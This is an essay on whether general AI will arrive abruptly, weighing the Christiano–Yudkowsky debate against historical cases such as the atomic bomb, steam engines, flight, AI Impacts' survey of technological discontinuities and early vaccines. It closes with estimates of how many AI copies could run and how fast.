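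The 7,000-year jump in the history of explosives came from the change of fuel. Chemical and nuclear reactions release energy on very different scales, with nothing in between. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy stored in various materials. Hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in the comparison, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram. Tritium, the poorest nuclear fuel, holds more than 580,000, about 4,000 times as much, and uranium holds 80 million. Chain reactions don't explain the jump, since Grace pointed out that older explosives also work by them.

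Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to this gap. Yudkowsky's analogy between AI and the bomb was about what happens inside a single pile of uranium, so it gives no reason to expect AI to arrive abruptly, as the bomb did.

A large gap in energy doesn't guarantee a powerful first version, though. Grace gave the example of turbojet cars, which can go much faster than piston-engine cars. The first turbojet cars to break the speed record beat it by only a little, and later ones raised it further. Nuclear bombs could have started the same way, using their fuel so inefficiently that they were hardly better than TNT. She thought that critical mass prevented this, since a nuclear weapon that is too small or too loosely built doesn't explode at all. In her view, people could have worked on nuclear weapons for centuries on a tiny budget without ever making a weak one.

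A reader disputed this. Engineers can make nuclear weapons of almost any size, and the American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. A bomb made from poor-quality plutonium would tend to fizzle, blowing itself apart before much of the fuel had reacted. Another reader replied that Grace probably meant power per kilogram, and that a weak bomb is no use as a first step if it is as hard to make as a strong one.

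The figures that Wellerstein quotes from Taylor support Grace on this point. The least efficient fission warheads produced about 0.0005 kilotons per kilogram, 500 times as much as TNT. A fizzle would do worse, but a five-tonne bomb that fizzled at 100 tons would still release as much energy as 20 times its weight in TNT. Even a poor nuclear weapon, if it works at all, seems to release far more energy for its weight than a chemical one.

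In the last section's model, the lowest nuclear threshold was already far above anything chemical explosives could do. This case refutes the claims that first versions always have small effects and that a technology cannot matter while it is a thousandth as good as it will become. But the result depended on facts about atoms that do not carry over to software. Language models came in many levels of ability from the start, and the early ones were of little use.

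In September 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels or almost anything else, while Yudkowsky was in effect saying that it would be like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky did not quite accept that description. He said he was much more worried about AGI than about coal or nuclear weapons because he expected it to be different from all of these. So even for Yudkowsky, the bomb shows only that such jumps are possible, and the case for expecting one from AI has to rest on other arguments.

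### Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The damage from the first atomic bombs is easier to judge next to the same air force's earlier conventional raids. On the night of 9 March 1945, American B-29 bombers attacked Tokyo with incendiary bombs. *Perdition*, an article on the firebombing, reports that 279 aircraft took part, an estimated 100,000 people died and a million lost their homes. The fullest early account of the atomic bombings comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official investigation that sent staff to Japan after the surrender and reported in July 1946. Later estimates of the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki are higher than its figures.

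| | Tokyo, 9–10 March | Hiroshima, 6 August | Nagasaki, 9 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that dropped bombs | 279 | 1 | 1 |
| Weapons | 1,665 tons of incendiaries | one bomb of 15 kilotons | one bomb of 21 kilotons |
| Area destroyed | 15.8 square miles | over 4 square miles | under 2 square miles |
| People killed | about 100,000 | 60,000 to 70,000 | about 40,000 |
| B-29s needed to do equal damage with ordinary bombs | 279 | 220 | 125 |

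The Tokyo raid burned more than twice as much ground as both atomic bombs together. The Survey estimated that a raid to match Hiroshima would have needed 220 aircraft carrying 2,100 tons of incendiaries, high explosive and fragmentation bombs, only a seventh of the atomic bomb's official yield of 15,000 tons of TNT. One big explosion wastes most of its energy on the nearest ground, where a much smaller one would have been enough. Thousands of small bombs spread their energy out, and when they are incendiaries, much of the heat comes from the city's burning buildings. By this estimate, the Hiroshima bomb did as much damage as a bit more than 400 times its weight in ordinary bombs. That is a large advantage, but only about a tenth of the 4,500 times that we get by comparing energy.

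The saving in aircraft was smaller than it sounds, because Japan could hardly defend itself by then. In ten days of fire raids that March, the Americans lost 22 planes in 1,595 flights. At that rate, they would have lost about three planes in a 220-plane raid on Hiroshima.

The bomb also did not cripple the city's industry. Hiroshima's big factories, which accounted for 74% of its industrial production, stood on the outskirts and were almost undamaged. The Survey found that 94% of their workers escaped injury, and thought that the factories could have been working almost normally within 30 days. Trains ran through the city again two days after the explosion.

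The next bombs would not have changed the scale of the campaign very quickly either. In a telephone call on 13 August 1945, Colonel L. E. Seeman, an assistant to the head of the Manhattan Project, told General John Hull, who helped to plan the war in the Pacific, that he expected the next bomb within about ten days and about three a month after that (transcript in Wellerstein, 2012, *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*). They discussed whether to drop each bomb as it arrived or save several to use together in support of an invasion. By the Survey's conversion, three Hiroshima bombs a month would have equalled about 6,300 tons of ordinary bombs. American aircraft dropped 42,700 tons on Japan in July, and their commanders planned to reach 115,000 tons a month.

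For the first few months, the atomic bomb added only modestly to the physical destruction of a campaign that had already burned dozens of cities. Its larger effect was to make cities much harder to defend. A country that shot down nine in ten of 220 conventional bombers would save most of the target city, but if every plane might carry an atomic bomb, the same defence would fail as soon as one got through. The Survey estimated that the bomb made a single bomber 50 to 250 times as destructive, and warned that it would be rash to count on stopping every enemy plane. This mattered little over Japan in August 1945, where the Americans already controlled the air, but it mattered a great deal to any government thinking about the next war.

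### Did the bombs end the war?

Japan surrendered within days of the two bombings, so many people credit the bombs with ending the war. If they are right, the first nuclear weapons had a very large effect within a week, despite their low tonnage. Historians disagree about this. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the Soviet Union also entered the war against Japan and attacked its forces in Manchuria, and the effects of the two events are hard to separate. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa is the best-known historian who gives more weight to the Soviet attack, and Richard Frank is prominent among those who give more weight to the bombs.

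According to the Survey, the six members of Japan's Supreme War Direction Council, an inner cabinet, agreed by the summer that the war should end. Three were prepared to accept the Allied terms, while the army minister and the two chiefs of staff wanted to hold out for better ones. Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war did not change this split. But the prime minister was able to use the fear of more atomic bombs to bring the Emperor directly into the discussion, and the Emperor decided to surrender.

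Sadao Asada, whose 1998 article Wellerstein summarised for a reader, reaches a similar view from the Japanese side. He argues that the Soviet attack was the greater strategic blow but the bombs were more of a surprise, and that together they gave the members who wanted peace a way to break the deadlock. The bombs also let the army save face, because losing to a new weapon that nobody could defend against was less shameful than losing to an ordinary enemy.

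Ward Wilson, a writer on nuclear weapons who joined the same discussion, doubts that the atomic bombs mattered much to Japan's surrender. The Americans bombed 68 Japanese cities that summer, and he asks why the government would surrender over two of them after enduring the bombing of the other 66. By his count, nine cities of more than 100,000 people remained unbombed after Nagasaki. Three were on Hokkaido, out of range of the American bases, and the US secretary of war had taken Kyoto off the target list for its religious and cultural importance, which left five. Wilson argues that leaders who thought strategically would have seen that a few more atomic bombs could do little damage beyond what Japan had already suffered.

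Wilson's arithmetic is hard to fault, but it doesn't refute Asada, who claims that the bombs changed the argument within a divided cabinet, not that they did unbearable extra damage. A surprise or an excuse can change an argument whatever the tonnage. The Survey's account fits Asada's view better than Wilson's, but it doesn't settle how much the bombs added to the effect of the Soviet attack, which came three days after the first bomb.

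Even if the bombs were the deciding factor in Japan's surrender, they may only have brought it forward. In the Survey's opinion, Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and in all probability before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. This opinion deserves some caution because the Survey existed to study air power, credited ordinary bombing with winning the war, and relied on what Japanese leaders said after their defeat. If it is correct, the bombs shortened the war by a few months at most and did not change who won.

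Yudkowsky raised this point himself in his exchange with Christiano. He asked whether Christiano would dismiss the atomic bomb as unimportant too, if he was going to dismiss the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. The bomb, he said, arguably hadn't changed the outcome of the war or done much that a large number of ordinary weapons couldn't. In his telling, the Americans had bluffed Japan into believing they could drop a bomb every week. The bluff was smaller than he suggests, since Seeman expected a bomb roughly every ten days. Yudkowsky added that someone who thinks in terms of whole industries could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, especially one of destruction against total spending. The AI Impacts estimate of average cost is close to being that graph.

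Christiano replied that the bomb was a more sudden advance than almost any other technology, but not nearly as sudden as what Yudkowsky expected of AI. The Manhattan Project had taken years and cost tens of billions of dollars in today's money. He said that a few more years and a few more tens of billions then produced a significant, though not insane, improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar. He also thought the bomb appeared in America partly because the country was spending so much on weapons. By his estimate, America accounted for about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project was only a couple of per cent of the American total.

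The correction weakens his point somewhat. If the project had absorbed most of the country's military effort, its large result would have needed no special explanation. But it took two per cent of the munitions budget and produced the most feared weapon in history, which looks more like the concentrated breakthrough that Yudkowsky had in mind. Two per cent was still an enormous sum, and governments spent that much because physicists had already worked out in outline what the result would be.

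### Did anyone heed the warning?

People who hope that the first general AI will be weak often hope that it will serve as a warning. The atomic bomb is one of the clearest historical tests of that hope. Its first version publicly killed more than 100,000 people, years before anyone could build enough bombs to destroy a whole country.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote a parable that seems to describe the future but is about the atomic bomb in 1945. A large Western country, "Nacirema" ("American" spelled backwards), rushes a prototype of a powerful new technology into use in a poor foreign country, and hundreds of thousands of people die. The technology takes years to double in power, and experts expect the country's great rival to need a decade or more to copy it. A famous genius (the mathematician John von Neumann) proposes telling the rival to accept inspections or be destroyed. The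 politicians don't issue the ultimatum, the rival succeeds in half the expected time, and an arms race begins.

Gwern concluded that politicians failed an easy test. The physics was well established, eminent scientists explained the danger, deaths from a weak early version had proved it, and politicians had years to act. AI will be harder to understand and more useful in civilian life, and he did not expect it to give such a clear warning. He thought early general AI would either do little harm or not look like a serious problem until it was too late.

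One reader objected that von Neumann favoured a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, and that it was the philosopher Bertrand Russell who proposed an ultimatum, to bring about world government. Another pointed out that inspections would have meant placing foreign inspectors in every research institute in the Soviet Union and in every other country that might want a bomb, and going to war with any that refused. A third argued that Stalin would never have agreed and that America had too few bombs to be sure of winning.

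The stockpile figures support the third reader's view. At the end of 1947 the United States had 13 bombs. By the Survey's conversion for Hiroshima, they would have done about as much damage as 27,000 tons of ordinary bombs, or 2% of the tonnage the Allies had dropped inside Germany. Germany kept fighting until armies occupied it. The first bombs were frightening, but there were too few of them to force a country to stop fighting. By the time the United States had hundreds, in 1950, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of its own.

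So the parable establishes less than Gwern claims. It shows that a horrifying demonstration did not prevent an arms race, but not that governments ignored a good plan, since the plan on offer probably meant a third world war. The warning also had some effect in the longer run. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, governments have signed treaties against the spread of the bomb, and by 2009 the United States had cut its stockpile by 84% from the peak. We can't say with any confidence how much of this is due to the memory of Hiroshima and how much to fear of the far larger weapons that followed.

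People can also learn the wrong lesson about later versions of a technology from a weak first one. The Survey found that about 400 people had been in Nagasaki's tunnel shelters, which had room for roughly 100,000, and that nearly all of the 400 survived, even those almost directly under the explosion. It concluded that shelters, evacuation and warnings could cut casualties to a twentieth or less, and it recommended that America prepare them. This was sensible advice about the bombs of 1945. The Hiroshima bomb flattened brick buildings up to 7,300 feet away, but by the cube-root rule the 25-megaton bomb that the United States deployed from 1960 would do the same up to about 16 miles away, and few cities could evacuate that far on an air-raid warning. Similarly, after an accident with an early AI system, people could prepare only for another accident of the same size.

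## Do most new technologies start with little effect?

In 2021 Christiano asked whether any technology apart from nuclear weapons had arrived with the kind of sudden effect that Yudkowsky expected of AI. Yudkowsky said he could as easily point to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, the Flyer. Christiano thought the Flyer supported his own view, because engineers had to make it much better before it became important.

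His argument relies on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If nearly all new technologies have had little effect at first, we should expect the same of general AI, unless we know something about AI that sets it apart.

### Why first versions should be poor

Christiano, Cotra and Shulman had both examples of this pattern and reasons to expect it. Their reasons were that more people work on an invention when it promises a large return, and that making anything valuable generally takes a lot of work. Christiano was slightly more confident in the second claim. Together, the claims suggest that a crowd of investors and engineers will build many poor versions before a good one. By the time the technology has a large effect, it has an industry behind it, and its products are no longer prototypes.

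The argument applies to AI only if AI is an ordinary technology of this kind. Christiano was sure it was. He called deep learning, the method behind modern AI, an "absolutely stereotypical industry" that was growing fast and becoming more predictable. If AlexNet was AI's first flight, as Cotra suggested, general AI systems will be more like airliners than the Wright Flyer.

Engineers have another reason to make a poor version first. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, points out that people who want to do something for the first time improve whatever the feat requires and give up the rest. For example, designers of a bomber that must cross an ocean sacrifice bomb load for range. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his rivals were working on designs that were more practical but harder to get right. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the atomic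 bomb, whose designers had little time and very little nuclear material, so they had to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. AI developers are usually closer to Maiman's position, since they can try out an idea cheaply on a small model.

Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work, but said Christiano also had to assume that general AI would cost something like $100 billion, that several companies would spend $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion would already buy a lot of benefit. Yudkowsky thought that a breakthrough might take 20 people, or 200, and that there isn't always an earlier product that can do much of the same job. He asked which cryptocurrency had come out a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

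Bitcoin may well have had no useful predecessor of that kind, but its first version had very little effect. In May 2010, more than a year after Bitcoin started, a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. So even if Christiano is wrong about useful predecessors, he could still be right that first versions matter little.

### Steam engines and aeroplanes

The steam engine was a poor machine for a long time. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 that had no piston. Steam filled a vessel, cold water on the outside condensed it, and the vacuum drew water up a pipe. A vacuum can't lift water much more than 30 feet, and the boilers of the time couldn't safely push it much higher, so mine owners had little use for the pump. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 had a piston and could drain a mine 150 feet deep. It wasted more than 99% of the energy in its coal, but its main customers were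 coal mines, which had plenty of coal too poor to sell.

Engineers compared engines by how much work each did on a bushel of coal, which weighed 84 pounds or a little more. They measured the work in foot-pounds. One foot-pound is the work needed to raise a pound of water by one foot.

| Engine | Work per bushel of coal | Share of the coal's energy put to use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Newcomen engines, about 1770 | 5.6 million foot-pounds | about 0.6% |
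| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1770s | 9.5 million | about 1% |
| James Watt's engines, late 1770s | about 20 million | about 2% |
| Cornish mine engines, average in the 1840s | about 65 million | about 6% |

Watt kept the cylinder hot between strokes by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, a great improvement that came more than half a century after Newcomen's first steam engine. A commenter on Korzekwa's article wrote that before Watt, steam was arguably worse than wind, water or muscle for everything except pumping out coal mines. John Kanefsky estimated that even in 1800, Britain got about 35,000 horsepower from steam and 120,000 from water.

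Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker before 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.4 between 1850 and 1870, about 140 years after Newcomen's engine. G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that without Watt's engines, Britain would have reached its 1801 national income about a month later. Both estimates mainly measure steam's savings for people who needed power, so they may miss indirect benefits, such as coal from mines that nobody could have drained otherwise. But these benefits would have to be enormous to make steam's first century as important as its second.

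Flight developed faster. On 17 December 1903 the Wright Flyer covered 120 feet on its first flight and 852 feet on its longest, which lasted 59 seconds. A gust of wind then wrecked it, and it never flew again. Less than two years later the Wright brothers flew an improved machine 24 miles in 39 minutes. The US Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909. In 1911 an Italian pilot in Libya dropped four small bombs by hand. They were the first bombs dropped from an aeroplane in war, and they did little damage. The first airline with a timetable opened in Florida in 1914, carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay, and closed after about four months.

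The First World War turned aircraft manufacturing into an industry, and the warring countries built well over 100,000 aircraft. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, is reputed to be the first airliner that could make money from passengers alone. Ships carried most of the people who crossed the Atlantic until the late 1950s. Aircraft therefore had a large effect on war a little over ten years after their invention, but took more than thirty to have one on travel.

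Bensinger wondered whether the Wright brothers had known an important secret that other people missed. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano would accept this, but only because the industry was tiny and the invention was nearly worthless at first. Christiano did say that the small number of people working on flight and the small value of the first aeroplanes were closely connected. On his view, two bicycle makers could be the first to succeed because nobody with a lot of money thought being first was worth much.

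### A survey of sudden jumps

We can't get a base rate from two examples, especially ones that one side of the argument cites so often. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, chess programs and deaths from syphilis. The researchers looked for discontinuities, meaning jumps far above the earlier trend, and measured each one in years of normal progress, as they did for the bomb. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, a new machine that takes it to 800 five years later is 95 years ahead of the trend, because it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five.

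*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a jump of at least ten years' worth of progress in 20 of 38 trends, and of at least a century's worth in 15. Some of these trends were too patchy for anyone to say what to expect next. Twelve trends had a jump of at least a century that clearly broke from a well-established pattern. Ten events caused all the jumps in these 12 trends, and the paper describes each one.

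| Event | What jumped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Much taller pyramids within about a century, then no new record for nearly 4,000 years |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | Ran at a loss for years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Failed after about a month |
| Second working cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | A lasting connection |
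| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | Shelled Paris from 75 miles away, with small shells and poor accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Won a newspaper's cash prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Became the world's busiest bridge for motor vehicles |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | An arms race |
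| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | Cut the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | Warmer superconductors by 1988 |

A technology can be far ahead of a trend and still have little effect on the world. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size but was a commercial failure. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. One of Korzekwa's critics claimed that the cable immediately made communication across the ocean more than ten million times as fast. That may be true of a single electrical pulse, but a 25-word message took about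 four hours, compared with more than a week by sea.

Penicillin is one of the most famous drugs in history, yet AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, one of its main early uses. Doctors already had an effective drug, though a very unpleasant one, and deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use.

The Atlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, Grace calculates, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But an aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to compete, and aeroplanes kept getting faster during the 16 years it took to reach that range. The first one to cross was four times as fast as the best liner, which put it centuries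 ahead of the trend. The speed record for aircraft rose quite steadily in the same years, and AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress in that record between 1903 and 1976.

AI Impacts also sorted the trends by what they measured. The table counts every jump, including the doubtful ones.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
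|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A physical quantity, such as the energy of a particle beam | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 4 |

This is roughly what Cotra would predict. She thought progress should be smooth in things many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in things almost nobody is trying to improve, such as the height of the first flights. Buyers care about how well a product works, and the researchers found no large jumps in that. But they looked at only six trends of that kind, and they used their own judgement to classify the trends. Grace listed whether more effort makes progress smoother as a question the project had not yet answered.

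The forecast for AI depends on which of the survey's figures we use. Each trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years on average, which gives about a 1% chance in any decade. But there was very little progress in most of those years, and 14% of the improvement that did happen came in large, clear jumps. The 14% figure is a better guide to a technology that is improving quickly, so someone who knew nothing else about AI might put the chance of a jump at about one in seven. Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of a fast takeoff is for a different event, but it is well above one in seven, so he can't have been relying on a low base rate alone.

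Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change came at about the same time as a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBCO and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Korzekwa also found that new technologies tend to improve quickly after a poor start. So even if the first general AI has little effect, its successors may follow soon.

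### How AI Impacts chose its cases

The researchers looked for trends with jumps in progress rather than choosing trends at random. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they gathered about 90 suggestions, some by searching for images of steep graphs and some by asking the public. Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. They followed up the promising cases for which they could find data, and left about 50 suggestions unfinished or untouched. A random selection of technologies would probably contain fewer jumps, and the researchers present their figures as a loose upper limit.

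In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies and judged that 12 had seen a big jump. He guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of these jumps as large and clear, or four in 50 (8%). One reader thought even 8% might be too high, because AI Impacts had selected promising candidates at several stages before it calculated anything.

But the method is also biased in the other direction. AI Impacts needed at least two earlier data points to show the trend before it could measure a jump. An invention that lets people do something entirely new has no earlier data points, so it can't count as a jump, however large its effect. Bensinger and Yudkowsky would most like to compare general AI with inventions of this kind.

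Another problem, raised by a critic of Korzekwa's article, is that people pick the technology, the period and the measure after the event. The critic added that every curve looks smooth if we zoom in far enough, even that of an AI that improves itself to superintelligence in a day. The critic's example was the steam engine, where the answer depends on which version we count as the first. Newcomen's engine was a commercial success, but the steam-powered toys of antiquity had no effect for well over a thousand years. Korzekwa replied that new technologies usually start with little effect but that this is not a law, and that the development of the bomb should make us more worried about AI.

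The critic is right that hindsight makes it easy to find a smooth curve, but it makes it just as easy to find a sudden one, such as the ten-million-fold improvement in the telegraph. The fairest measure is one that users cared about at the time, such as the cost of pumping water or the price of a ticket. By that measure, steam and flight were both weak at first.

### X-rays and smallpox vaccine

X-rays had an effect almost at once. Wilhelm Röntgen, a German physicist, discovered them in November 1895 and announced them at the end of December. By February 1896, doctors in several countries were using them to find needles, bullets and broken bones. The first pictures were poor. An exposure could take 20 minutes, and doctors who did not know the danger burned their patients and themselves. But nobody had been able to see a bone inside a living person before, so even a blurred picture was a great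 improvement.

Doctors could start using X-rays as soon as the news arrived because many physics laboratories already owned, for other purposes, the glass tubes and high-voltage coils that produced them. The effect was narrow. X-rays helped people with fractures and bullet wounds, but they did not noticeably lower the death rate in their first few years.

The first smallpox vaccine was much worse than later vaccines, but it saved a very large number of lives within about 20 years. In 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease, and showed that he could not then catch smallpox. Jenner published his results in 1798, and by 1801, by his own estimate, doctors had vaccinated 100,000 people in Britain. In Sweden, where the clergy kept careful records of deaths, smallpox killed about 12,000 people in the epidemic year of 1800 and only 11 in 1822. Protection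 from Jenner's vaccine wore off, and doctors usually passed it from one person's arm to another's, which could spread other diseases.

Christiano could point out that the vaccine had a worse predecessor. British doctors had been deliberately infecting people with smallpox since the 1720s. About one or two in a hundred died, compared with 20 or 30 in a hundred who caught the disease naturally. By Jenner's time, doctors therefore knew the procedure and the public was used to the idea. But Jenner's vaccine didn't need decades of improvement before it mattered, and it needed no factories, because each patient's arm produced more of it. An early version can evidently have a large effect quickly if it meets an urgent need, fits into existing practice and is easy to copy. Software is also easy to copy, which makes the vaccine a more worrying comparison for AI than the steam engine.

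### What can bridges tell us about AI?

Bensinger agreed that a technology chosen at random would probably have a low impact, but thought this was of very little use once we knew which technology it was. He argued that steamships and telescopes never changed the world as human intelligence has. He compared relying on the base rate to worrying that a bookshop might not have any books because most shops don't sell them.

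Shah agreed that details matter more than base rates. Suppose somebody tells us that Alice, a stranger, has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. We should doubt it, even though all our evidence is about other people's houses. If we then learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, we should change our minds. Shah did not think anyone had shown him comparable evidence that AI was an exception, so he stayed near his low starting probability, which he put at 5% for illustration.

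Richard Ngo, an AI researcher in the discussion, thought Bensinger was underrating historical examples. He argued that even if bridges and brains have nothing in common, the same kind of people work on both. We can therefore learn from history how rare great insights are, and whether people tend to exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies. Bensinger replied with a thought experiment in which an alien tells someone in 1800 that a new kind of physics will make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. In his view, that person could learn far more about the bomb's power from even a rough calculation than from the fact that people got too excited about the first steam engines.

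They were partly answering different questions. The rarity of great insights helps us estimate how likely somebody is to suddenly build a powerful AI, but not what that AI could do. If the first general AI reasons about science as well as a skilled person, Bensinger is right that bridge lengths add almost nothing to what we know about its abilities. The base rate is more useful for predicting whether that system will have weaker but still valuable predecessors.

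Cotra made a similar distinction when she told Bensinger that the historical cases were not meant to forecast the peak. She thought AI Impacts was asking how often a clever idea greatly improves something that people already spend a lot of money to improve, which is a question about the path to mature AI.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole style of reasoning. He said that the Wright Flyer flew and earlier machines didn't, and that this was just something that happened. People can fit it into a grand story about travel afterwards, but he doubted that anyone at the time could have used the story to predict it. The Wrights had built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He compared Christiano and Shulman to people at the dawn of humanity measuring how high each species could fly to work out whether one would ever leave the atmosphere.

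Cotra answered that Christiano did not deny that the first flight was sudden. Christiano predicted only that flight would take a long time to have a big effect on travel, and it did. Yudkowsky's account explains why nobody could have predicted the date of the first flight, but gives no reason to expect a first flight to matter at once. To argue that early AI would have an immediate effect, he needs his other claim, that an AI above some level of ability could improve itself or bypass the existing economy.

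Shulman replied most directly to Bensinger, arguing that people have explored an enormous range of ideas, including in computer science, and that progress with thousands or millions of contributors has mostly been fairly smooth. He already expected a wild acceleration once AI began to improve AI. If a secret algorithm with no worse predecessors also produced a huge leap at that moment, he said, it would be a "separate, additional miracle". Because such leaps are very rare, he thought people should treat any scenario that includes one as much less likely.

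The penalty is smaller if the leap sets off the acceleration, as Yudkowsky believed, because no extra coincidence is then needed for the two to happen together. But the leap would still be rare. Shulman also pointed out that AI systems had been overtaking people in one field after another for decades, while using far less computing power than a human brain. That looks more like a gradual process than the sudden appearance of a single missing idea.

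### Crowded and neglected fields

Christiano's argument is strongest where many people are already trying to improve the thing being measured. For example, programmers had competed for decades to write better chess programs, and AI Impacts found that the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. Grace writes that progress was so smooth that a result only four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

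Far fewer people worked on Go programs, and progress was less regular. Christiano estimated the old rate of improvement at about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's Go programs ended up about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at the old rate in about five years. After allowing for faster computers and for tests that overstated the new program's strength, he estimated the jump at about ten years of progress. He did not find this very troubling, because so few people had been working on Go programs before.

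Machine translation is a harder case for Christiano, since many people wanted better translation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out in 2017. By his reading of the original paper, it cut the computing needed by a factor of about 100 for English to German and about 10 for English to French. He accepted that this was a big improvement, but predicted that improvements would get smaller as the field grew. He would be surprised if any single future idea helped more than quadrupling the computing power. Yudkowsky expected more improvements as big as the transformer.

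The argument is weaker for a new approach that few people are working on. Christiano's side says that successful new approaches start out worse than the established method but improve faster and eventually overtake it, as aeroplanes overtook ships. But one critic thought this strengthened the case for a fast takeoff, because investors neglect the new method while it is worse, so it still has many easy improvements left when they switch. Cars were in this position for years, while most people still relied on horses. If general AI comes from the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, no industry will have sold its poor early versions first.

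Even a neglected approach usually needs years of work before it matters. Eight researchers at Google designed the transformer, which immediately brought a large improvement on one measure, but most people had never used anything like it until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, after companies had spent five years making the models much larger. Five years is still short compared with the wait for a profitable airliner. When the transformer appeared, the field already had rich companies, large data centres and many trained engineers, much as the world already had many physics laboratories when X-rays were discovered. The next new approach to AI will have far more companies, data centres and engineers behind it.

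## What could multiply the effect of a weak general AI?

The developer of a general AI system can run many copies of it, run each copy faster than a person works, and use the copies to help build the next system. Even a system that is weak compared with its successors could therefore have far more effect than one extra employee, as long as each copy can do something useful.

### How many copies?

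Developers train a system by carrying out one enormous calculation. Using the finished system takes far less computing, so the computers that trained it can afterwards run many copies. Suppose that training takes 10^27 operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), spread over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The computers then perform

10^27 / (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second

If one copy needs 10^14 operations a second, which is within the wide range of estimates for the human brain, the same computers can run about 1.2 million copies at once, close to the number of people on active duty in the American armed forces.

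The figure for training is realistic. One outside analyst guessed, from Anthropic's total supply of computing power, that the company used about 10^27 operations to train Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. The largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). If that continued and each copy took the same computing power to run, 1.2 million copies would become more than 100 million in three years. Larger models usually need more computing power to run, so the number of copies would grow more slowly.

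The figure of 10^14 is much less certain, because the leading developers don't publish what their models need. If a copy needed 10^16 operations a second, there would be only 12,000 copies. Prices provide a separate check on the number of copies. Claw Times reports that nine Claude agents in an Anthropic experiment did about 800 hours of AI safety research in total for $18,000, or about $22 an hour for each agent. That is cheap for a researcher, but at that price 1.2 million agents would cost about $230 billion a year, and a company with a billion dollars to spend could keep only about 5,200 of them running day and night. The $22 includes the computing for the agents' experiments and any profit the seller makes, so a developer would pay less on its own machines. A developer might run something like a million copies if it stopped serving customers and running experiments, but far fewer if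 it carried on with its business.

### How fast?

Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word, so this is roughly 2,400 words a minute, about fifteen times as fast as a person talks. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). A copy of a model can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

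Extra copies help when people can divide a job into parts. Extra speed helps even when each step has to wait for the one before. Engineers who build parallel computers use a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n copies finish the whole job faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

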